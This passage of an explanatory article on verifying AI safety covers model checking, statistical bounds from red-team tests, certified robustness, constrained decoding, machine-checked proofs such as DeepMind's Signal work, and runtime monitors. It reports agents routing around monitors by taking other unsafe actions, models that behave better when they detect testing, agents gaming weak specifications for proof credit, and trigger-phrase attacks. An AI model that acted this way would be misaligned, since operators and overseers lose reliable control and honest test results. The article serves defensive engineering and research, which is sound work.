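where p might be 0.1% or one in a million. The claim is precise only if the developer also states what is random. If the prompt is fixed, only the seed varies. If the prompt varies too, the developer has to name a distribution of prompts, such as the requests that customers sent last month.

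A computer can calculate the failure probability exactly if there is a probabilistic model of the system. Otherwise the developer has to run the system many times and work out a bound on that probability from the results.

### Calculating the probability exactly

Suppose an agent works in steps. At each step it finishes its task with probability 0.10, breaks a rule with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. This is a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Let x be the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule. Either it does so at the next step, or it continues and faces the same probability again, so

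x = 0.001 + 0.899x, which gives x = 0.001/0.101 = 0.0099.

The chance is about 1%, ten times the chance at a single step, because the agent takes about ten steps on average.

Probabilistic model checkers do the same calculation for chains far too large to solve by hand. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), an overview of the field, names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as mature general-purpose tools. In PRISM's language, the agent is:

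```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 working, 1 finished, 2 rule broken
  [] s=0 -> 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.001:(s'=2) + 0.899:(s'=0);
  [] s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

The specification `P<=0.01 [ F s=2 ]` means that the probability of ever reaching state 2 is at most 1%. PRISM would report that it holds. PRISM does no sampling here, so the result needs no confidence level and is a proof about the chain, like any other model-checking result.

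Some events, such as what a hostile user will type, have no sensible probability. An engineer can leave these as free choices, which turns the chain into a *Markov decision process*, and the checker then finds the choices that make failure most likely. If a user could send hard requests that raise the chance of breaking the rule to 0.005 per step, the highest overall chance of failure under any mix of easy and hard requests would be 0.005/0.105, or 4.8%.

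### Where the probabilities come from

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, and these probabilities can serve as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats each partial text as a state and each next token as a transition, then analyzes the resulting chain with the model checker Storm. A full vocabulary would produce far too many states, so the method keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a limit such as three tokens or 90% of the probability. All other tokens lead to a single "rest" state, where the analysis stops.

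The rest state soon takes up most of the probability. If the kept tokens cover exactly 90% of the probability at each step, ten-token texts made from them cover 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the other 65% falls in the rest state. A result that biased text has probability zero would then apply only to the 35%. Gross and colleagues correctly claim only that their results are exact for the bounded process, but users of the model get text from the unbounded one.

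Alternatively, engineers can describe the environment themselves and use the language model only to choose actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a Markov decision process whose states are short lists of whole numbers. Once the language model has chosen an action for each state, the result is a Markov chain that Storm can check. The language model must be "memoryless", meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Most agents read a growing record of what they have done, so a faithful chain would need a separate state for every possible record.

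The probabilities can also come from logs. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs. While the agent works, *ProbGuard* estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if that falls below a threshold. PRISM's arithmetic is still exact, but the probabilities in the chain are now estimates, and small errors in them matter. Suppose the 0.001 in the example came from one violation in 1,000 logged steps. The 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 0.00003 to 0.0056, so the agent's chance of ever breaking the rule could be from 0.03% to 5%.

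Work on larger systems is at an early stage. A team led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker plans to use PRISM to produce quantitative guarantees for AI systems that handle business processes, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. The announcement includes no results.

### Bounding the probability from samples

Without a trustworthy model, a tester can run the system n times and count failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate u at which this chance falls to 5%:

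(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

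| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | practically zero |

The row with 20 trials comes from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which warns against reading zero failures as proof that an evaluator never makes a mistake. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in a thousand would get a perfect score on it more often than not. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

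Kaur doesn't dismiss such tests. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a run with no harmful outputs below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Those seven are too small only for rare failures, which include the most catastrophic ones.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% changes the 3 in the formula to 6.9, so the same bound requires only about 2.3 times as many trials. Lowering the bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. A test with one failure is still useful, because the 95% bound rises only to about 4.7/n.

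The confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the particular system. If a developer tests 100 versions of a model that all fail 0.1% of the time, about five will pass 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer then publishes only those five results, they are no evidence that those versions are better than the rest. For the same reason, a developer who retrains a model until it passes a fixed set of 3,000 prompts needs new prompts to establish a bound.

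Testers can easily run trials that are not independent. Suppose a tester sends 30 prompts 100 times each and gets 3,000 answers without a failure. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the tester has run only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate across prompts is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Prompts written from a common template cause a milder version of the same problem. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

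Her example of unclear reporting is Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts led to a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users experience.

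### From one query to many

A small failure rate adds up. If each query fails with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent queries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

A service that handles a million queries a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still meet the 0.1% bound.

The 63% figure can change a great deal if failures are not independent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, uses the *union bound*, under which the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. For 100 queries that gives at most 10%, close to the 9.5% for independent queries. For 1,000 it gives 100%, which is no guarantee. At the other extreme, if all 1,000 queries always succeed or fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%. The average number of failures in 1,000 queries is one whether or not the failures are independent.

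The guaranteed probability that a whole conversation stays safe falls with each turn. If a model is safe with probability at least 0.99 at every turn, whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 turns is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to obtain a higher guarantee by sorting the states of a conversation into a few groups, bounding the risk within each group and in moving between them, and using the worst path through the groups. In tests on six models, measured safety was higher than the certified bound, which is consistent with the bound being valid but does not prove it.

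### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also give a guarantee against an adversary, provided the tester supplies the randomness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used this idea to prove robustness for image classifiers too large for the verifiers of the time.

They take any classifier f and build a new one, g, from it. To label an image x, g adds random noise to every pixel and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives its most likely label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance

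R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The proof finds the classifier most vulnerable to an attacker who moves the image by a distance d. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p at x, this one has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, it gives the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With the numbers above and d = 1, this is Φ(0.33), or 63%, so the label is still the most likely. At d = 1.16 it falls to 50%. Any other classifier is at least as likely to give the label after the move, so the theorem needs no information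 about the network's weights.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested 500 images:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Equivalent change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | One pixel value by about half its range |
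| 1.0 | 37% | One pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | Twice the change for a radius of 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 12% | Three times the change for a radius of 1.0 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier used for the first row labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, while the one used for the last row labelled 44% correctly.

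The guarantee applies to g, which the deployed system can only approximate by sampling. With 100 noisy copies per image, the system took 0.15 seconds per prediction and gave no answer 12% of the time. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later researchers improved the training and changed the shape of the noise to cover other kinds of alteration, and that some proved limits on the method.

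### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* leaves the model unchanged. The system returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled photographs that the network did not see in training. The developer scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8. For a new photograph, the system returns every label with a score of 0.8 or less, which means every label the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

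If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the set contains the correct label. The argument works for any network, because a bad one gets a high threshold and returns large sets.

The 90% is an average over photographs, so the sets could contain the right label for every clear photograph and miss it for every blurred one, as long as only one in ten is blurred. It is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 examples, and the actual rate varies between choices with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer, so it does not help a system that must act on a single answer.

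*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a related bound for language models. Some prompts lead to an unsafe answer only once in a million attempts, so sampling ten answers to each prompt would almost never reveal the risk. The method predicts a lower bound on how many answers the model can give to each prompt before the first unsafe one. Prompts with a low bound need stricter checks.

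### Certifying a language model's answers

Estimating a failure rate can take many samples, even for a fixed prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures in every configuration tested, at every temperature. The estimated failure rates started near zero and stabilized only after a moderate number of repeats.

When failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling, a tester can use *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a substitute model and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute. An answer that the substitute gives 1,000 times as often therefore counts for a thousandth. This method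 can estimate very small probabilities, but if the substitute rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer, the estimate can be far too low without any warning.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids that risk by adding up exact probabilities. Its program explores the tree of possible answers to one prompt and, whenever it reaches a text that breaks the rule, adds that text's probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true probability of a rule-breaking answer. The program chooses which branches to explore using patterns in the model's internal values that tend to accompany harmful text. If those patterns are a poor guide, the bound is weak but still correct, much as a bad register assignment cannot make CompCert produce a wrong program.

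One test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a single prompt and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The rule banned three strings, so even a warning that mentioned one of them would have counted as a violation. Ordinary sampling found no violations and put the probability of a violation between 0 and 5.2%. The tree search proved that it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. A lower bound like this can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

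*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer. In the three-token example, A, B and C come next with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose A is a complete and acceptable answer, C breaks the rule, and the verifier has not yet explored what follows B. The probability of an acceptable answer is then at least 0.665 and at most 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910. Exploring B narrows the range. The verifier always explores the most likely unfinished text next, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves everything above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

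They tested five models with public weights on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. A prompt combined an ordinary test request with adversarial instructions that urged the model to misbehave. They called a prompt *risky* if the model broke the rule with a probability above 10%, and *safe* otherwise. The numbers of prompts that the verifier proved risky, proved safe and left undecided on two of the tasks were:

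| Model | Toxic text | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. This method proved 279 of the toxicity prompts risky for the Llama model, while a verifier that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled answers proved only 34 risky.

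These verdicts are certain for each prompt, given the rule and the model. To extend them to the whole distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 as a random sample. On the third task, which tested whether models would reveal private email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky for every model.

"Safe" is a weak label in this experiment because it allows a violation in one answer out of ten. Proving a violation rate of at most 0.1% would require resolving at least 99.9% of the probability. On toxic text, the average bounds for Qwen3 4B were 68.4% and 90.8%, which left 22% unresolved even though no answer was longer than 32 tokens. The method is already good at proving that failures are common, but it cannot yet prove that they are rare in answers of normal length.

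Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the tree much larger. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled some of these chains and computed bounds only on the answer after each one. They found that reading the chain was a poor check on the final code. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security rules, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

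*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on describing the distribution of prompts. It is a programming language in which a tester defines a graph of related questions or facts and writes rules for picking random parts of it and turning them into prompts. For a conversation, each node can be a question, and a random path through the graph is a series of related questions. Lumos then runs the system on independent samples and computes a confidence interval.

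With it, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave safe advice at most 10% of the time in simulated right turns in the rain, and that Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The 24% can't be compared with the 42% above, which is a share of prompts rather than a chance of leaking. They argue that statistical certification from the outside is the strongest guarantee available for deployed language models. This is roughly true for a large model that testers can only query, but the bounds for single prompts are stronger and require access to the model's probabilities.

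### When inputs come from somewhere else

The sampling bounds above hold for the distribution that the tester sampled. Kaur argues that they imply nothing about any other distribution without an added assumption. Suppose a model fails only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, which appears in one in a billion ordinary requests. The model will almost certainly pass three million trials on ordinary requests, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail every time.

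The use of a system can also change without any attacker. A company might test a model on English requests and then launch it in countries where people write in other languages. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that monitor other models. It requires the monitored model's weights, decoding settings and standing instructions to stay the same, along with the distribution of prompts. If a change alters the distribution, the developer has to compute the certificate again.

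Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real requests. She points out that this difference is not necessarily a fault, because the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether they do. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which would make the test misleading even with the right prompts.

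One option is to include attacks in the distribution, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. The guarantee then covers attackers who choose prompts at random from the same collection, but real attackers search for prompts that work. If 0.1% of the prompts in the collection always succeed, an attacker who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding one. The attacker can then reuse that prompt and share it with others, so real attacks can succeed far more often than the 0.1% average over the distribution.

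Testers can also imitate the search. Kaur treats a whole attack campaign, in which an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply, as a single trial. Suppose such campaigns break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each independent campaign that fails then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the probability that it is unsafe starts at 50%, it falls to 10% after one failure and about 1.2% after two. To measure the 90% rate, testers need a model they already know to be unsafe, and almost no laboratory reports such a figure. The result also assumes that real attackers are no better than the experts.

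Separate bounds for each type of request help when someone can anticipate a change in use. Suppose the failure rate is at most 0.1% for ordinary requests and 2% for legal ones. If legal requests grow from 1% to 20% of the total, the overall bound can be recalculated without new tests, and it rises from about 0.12% to 0.48%. The overall rate cannot exceed 2% for any mix of these two types. This works only if the requests within each type stay the same, and a new type of request needs its own test.

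The objection is weaker when the guarantee covers every choice an adversary can make. In a Markov decision process, the checker finds the worst choices, so the engineer does not have to guess how often users will make them. Randomised smoothing covers every image within the radius, and the attacker cannot predict the noise. Wadhwa and colleagues note that researchers have adapted such methods to language models by altering tokens or the numbers that represent them, but people can rephrase a harmful request in ways that go beyond these small alterations.

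A bound for a single prompt also holds no matter how someone chose the prompt. A company whose software sends a model only a few hundred fixed prompts could compute a bound for each in two minutes, provided the answers are short. If the prompts include text from a customer or a web page, the company has to test a sample of them instead.

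## Proving things about the system around the model

The seL4 proof holds no matter what a user program does, because the program can reach the hardware only through the kernel. Engineers can put ordinary software in the same position between a language model and everything the model affects. A guarantee about that software then holds for every prompt, seed and set of weights, and nobody has to analyse the network. But the guarantee covers only what the software can check.

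### Constrained decoding

A language model produces text one token at a time, so software can restrict which tokens can come next. In constrained decoding, a developer writes a grammar for the permitted outputs. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete permitted text and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, so softmax gives them probability zero.

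Suppose a refund agent must answer either `{"approve": true}` or `{"approve": false}`. It has written `{"approve":` so far, and only four tokens have a real chance of coming next.

| Token | Logit | Ordinary probability | Probability under the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 0.644 | 0 |
| true | 2 | 0.237 | 0.731 |
| false | 1 | 0.087 | 0.269 |
| maybe | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |

The model gives "yes" the highest probability, but the grammar forbids it. The probabilities of the two permitted tokens keep their ratio and now sum to 1. After either token, the grammar allows only the closing brace, followed by the end-of-text marker.

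The proof that the output is valid is short. Call a text *extendable* if it can be completed into a text that fits the grammar. The empty text is extendable, and the software allows only tokens that keep the text extendable, so it stays extendable after every step. The software allows the end marker only when the text already fits the grammar, so any output that finishes with the marker is valid. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds even for a prompt written to make the model break the format.

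The guarantee doesn't cover output that stops early. If the developer limits the length of the output, the software may cut it off after `{"approve":`, which is not valid JSON. The software can also have bugs, partly because tokens do not line up with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain both "true" and the closing brace, and the same word may be one token or several fragments. If a developer bans only the token "password", the model can still write "pass" and then "word", so the software has to compare characters rather than tokens.

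A valid answer can still be wrong. `{"approve": true}` fits the grammar whether the customer is honest or fraudulent. The grammar can also make answers worse, because a model that would otherwise have asked for the order number now has to approve or refuse without it. Adding "unknown" as a third option would fix that.

Constrained decoding can also push a model towards text it would rarely write on its own. For example, a model might start with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The grammar allows only one continuation after each, and the model gives that continuation a probability of 1% after A and 90% after B. Without the grammar, the model would write the permitted B text 9% of the time and the permitted A text 0.9% of the time. With the grammar, it writes the A text 90% of the time, because the software rules out tokens one at a time and keeps A as long as it can still lead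 to a permitted text.

Within these limits, a grammar can restrict the values in an output as well as its format. If it allows only amounts from 0 to 100, the model cannot output a refund of £5,000. The software can also add the list of real account numbers to the grammar before each answer, so that the model cannot invent one. The model still has to judge whether a particular customer deserves £100.

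### Code that comes with a proof

A grammar can't express most useful properties of a program, but a checker can examine the program once the model has finished writing it. The model writes a proof along with the program, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof. Donaldson calls this "a marriage made in heaven", because the checker is a conventional program and nobody has to trust the model. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether the model made a mistake or was trying to deceive its users.

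A proof that the model finds by random sampling is as valid on the thousandth attempt as on the first. By contrast, a developer who retrains a model until it passes a fixed statistical test learns little from the pass.

Little software used to have proofs, mainly because they took so much work to write, and language models have greatly reduced that work. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. The machine-written proofs are wordier than human ones, though only 14 exceed 500 lines. Microsoft uses the same tools on its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces verified code for SHA-3, a standard way of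 computing a fingerprint of a file, and for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers.

Other projects report similar savings. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original CompCert took years, but a port starts from a finished design and proofs. In a talk, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about a safety check in the programming language Move. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

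### Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied the method to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe their proofs about libsignal as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

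The proofs concern two parts of the protocol. A handshake called PQXDH gives two people a shared secret, even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved the secrecy of the handshake and three further properties:

- forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages
- post-compromise security: the conversation becomes secure again after a temporary theft of keys
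- authentication: a message really comes from the person it appears to come from

Human experts and an AI agent first wrote the specifications in Lean, along with a formal description of what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use. Other agents then searched for proofs without human guidance, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification. The result was about 6.5 million lines of proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million of those lines deal with the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million with the instructions of the compiled program. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the total only as over three million. The proofs rest on about 26,000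 lines of specifications and processor description that users have to trust.

Because the proofs are about the compiled program, users do not have to trust the compiler, as they did with the original seL4 proof.

The project took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification, and that agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. The Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code, which made the analysis faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Google has not disclosed the cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 20 person-years that seL4 took.

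The proofs cover less than some headlines suggested. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) and Libnanews' *Signal*.

| Part of the system | How the proofs treat it |
|---|---|
| Setting up a one-to-one session and exchanging messages | Proved, for a small command-line program linked to libsignal |
| Low-level cryptographic routines | Represented by stated contracts and assumptions |
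| Generating keys | Excluded |
| The processor | Assumed to behave as the formal description states |
| The rest of the Signal app and the phone | Outside the proof |

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the attacker. *Computational* proofs treat attackers as programs with limited computing power and bound their chance of success. The computational proofs for Signal cover attackers with ordinary computers. Against a future attacker with a quantum computer, the team proved only the secrecy of the handshake, using a *symbolic* proof, which assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key.

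An app that copied each message before encrypting it could contain this verified code and still leak everything, as Tom's Hardware points out.

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. That could mean the code is secure or the specifications are too weak to reveal its faults, so the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated a security theorem. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem would have been, since an agent can fail to prove something true. But the test shows only that the specifications are strict enough to exclude those two bugs.

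Other researchers have studied the same protocol without its code. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) examines an earlier form of the ratchet with all its features, including messages that arrive out of order. The researchers proved post-compromise security and reported attacks and fixes. Such work can reveal design flaws that would affect every app that follows the protocol, but not coding mistakes in libsignal. Signal Shot, a public project run by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, aims to verify both the protocol and its Rust code.

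In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software. The agents also wrote their proofs about a conventional program, not a neural network.

### Why a wrong specification passes the checker

As with the one-line program m = lo, a proof can be valid even though the specification leaves out what its author wanted. The following Lean program claims to sort a list of numbers:

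```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

The first line returns an empty list whatever the input is. The theorem states that in the output, no number is followed by a smaller one. An empty list contains no numbers, so the theorem is true and Lean has no reason to reject it. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Adding

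```
(mySort xs).Perm xs
```

to the theorem would make it false for this program, and no model could then prove it.

Contradictory assumptions are worse than missing requirements. If a specification assumes both x < 5 and x > 5, every conclusion follows from it, and the prover will succeed on any program.

These gaps matter more when an untrusted model writes the code. A human programmer who knows what sorting means will usually write a program that sorts, even if the specification is incomplete. But an agent that gets credit for every accepted proof has a reason to find the easiest program that passes. *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for Lean, therefore forbids the agent that writes the code from changing the specification or the theorem. It also bans `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code instead of Lean's small trusted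 kernel. Nor may the agent choose a slower algorithm just because it is easier to prove correct, which the theorem alone would not prevent.

Such rules stop an agent from weakening the specification, but someone still has to write it correctly. The Signal researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and they spent most of their effort on specifications. Their work relies on 26,000 trusted lines, about three times as many as the seL4 kernel has in C, and an error in any of them could make a theorem mean something different from what readers think it means. Having a language model write the specifications too would be risky, because the models in Yang and colleagues' tests often failed to write acceptable ones.

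### Runtime monitors

An agent usually outputs an action, such as issuing a refund, and many actions have no proof that anyone could check. A runtime monitor is ordinary software that compares each action with a rule before it takes effect. If the rule limits refunds to £100, the monitor blocks a request for £5,000, whatever led the agent to make it.

Engineers can verify a monitor with conventional methods because it is short and its rule is precise. The guarantee holds only if the monitor decides correctly and the agent has no other way to act. An agent with the password to the payment system, for example, can issue a refund without going through the monitor.

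The rule also has to cover sequences of actions. An agent that issues ten refunds of £90 to the same customer pays out £900, though no single refund exceeds £100. The monitor can prevent this by keeping a running total, but it has to read and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the monitor may check both against a total of zero and approve both. GPUVerify checks programs for graphics processors for this kind of race.

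Monitors can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite moment, because they have to step in before the violation happens. For example, a monitor can enforce "never refund more than £100" by blocking any larger refund. It can't enforce "every customer eventually gets an answer", because at any moment the answer might still come, and blocking actions won't produce one.

Proofs about the software around a model can hold no matter what the model does. *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory from attackers who try to plant false entries in it. Its Lean proofs hold for any strategy the agent uses. One theorem states that, under stated conditions, the agent's operations and replies are the same in runs with different attacks. The machine-checked proofs cover a single user. They do not cover the system's probability bounds or the version in which many users share information.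 Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed errors in the specification, which the developers corrected.

### What happens to the task

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They sorted the studies by when the check takes place.

| When the check takes place | Studies | Main limitation |
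|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | 15 | Needs the complete plan, and usually a fixed workflow |
| Before each action, during the run | 8 | Cannot cover actions the agent has not chosen yet |
| After the run | 6 | Comes too late to prevent harm |
| No defined moment | 9 | – |

Some researchers consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, leaving about a third. The same researchers note that the guarantees of current monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. The rules that a monitor enforces can also be wrong. When language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

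Dantas and colleagues studied agents that carry out customer transactions, and measured the share of tasks that the agents completed both correctly and without breaking a rule. A monitor that blocked every action would prevent all violations, but this share would be zero. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. The researchers call this the *verifier tax*. When a monitor blocked an action, the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. For example, an agent that may not cancel an order without the customer's consent might change the order instead.

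The two percentages do not distinguish tasks that failed because of blocking from tasks the agents would have failed anyway. The finding also comes from a single study, which Dantas and colleagues want others to replicate. They graded the evidence for nine main claims in the field and gave seven the lowest rating, so further studies will probably produce quite different figures. Their count of studies is also rough. When they repeated the search four months later, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies and found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

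Even so, the result makes sense, because a monitor removes options from an agent but doesn't make it better at finding a safe one. Where a wrong action would be much worse than an unfinished task, a company can pass the blocked cases to its staff. But if staff end up handling most of the tasks, the company has little reason to use the agent.

### A verified fallback

Blocking an action makes a system safe only if doing nothing is safe. A monitor can safely block a refund, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second will hit an obstacle ahead if the monitor only rejects the steering network's commands. Such a system needs a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches control to it in time. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

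Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle and v the car's speed. Assume the brakes can always slow the car at a rate of at least b. Braking from speed v then takes a distance of at most v²/(2b), so the car can still stop in time as long as

d > v²/(2b).

The monitor has to keep this true. It checks every τ seconds, and between two checks the network might accelerate at the car's maximum rate, a. In that time the car would cover vτ + aτ²/2 and reach a speed of v + aτ. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if

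d > vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

If the monitor's check passes, the car will still have enough room to stop at the next check, whatever the network does until then. If the check fails, the monitor brakes while the car still has enough room to stop. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle.

With v = 20, a = 2, b = 6 and a check every tenth of a second, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.01 + 34, so the network has to hand over control about 36 metres from the obstacle. The proof takes a few lines and covers every network, including one with random weights. A verifier that analysed the network itself would have to be rerun after each retraining.

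But the proof depends on b. On a wet road where b is only 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 67 metres, so a monitor that triggers the brakes when the obstacle is 36 metres away will do so too late. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure d correctly and that the obstacle stays where it is. Algebra cannot confirm these assumptions, because they are about roads, brakes and pedestrians.

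### Guaranteed safe AI

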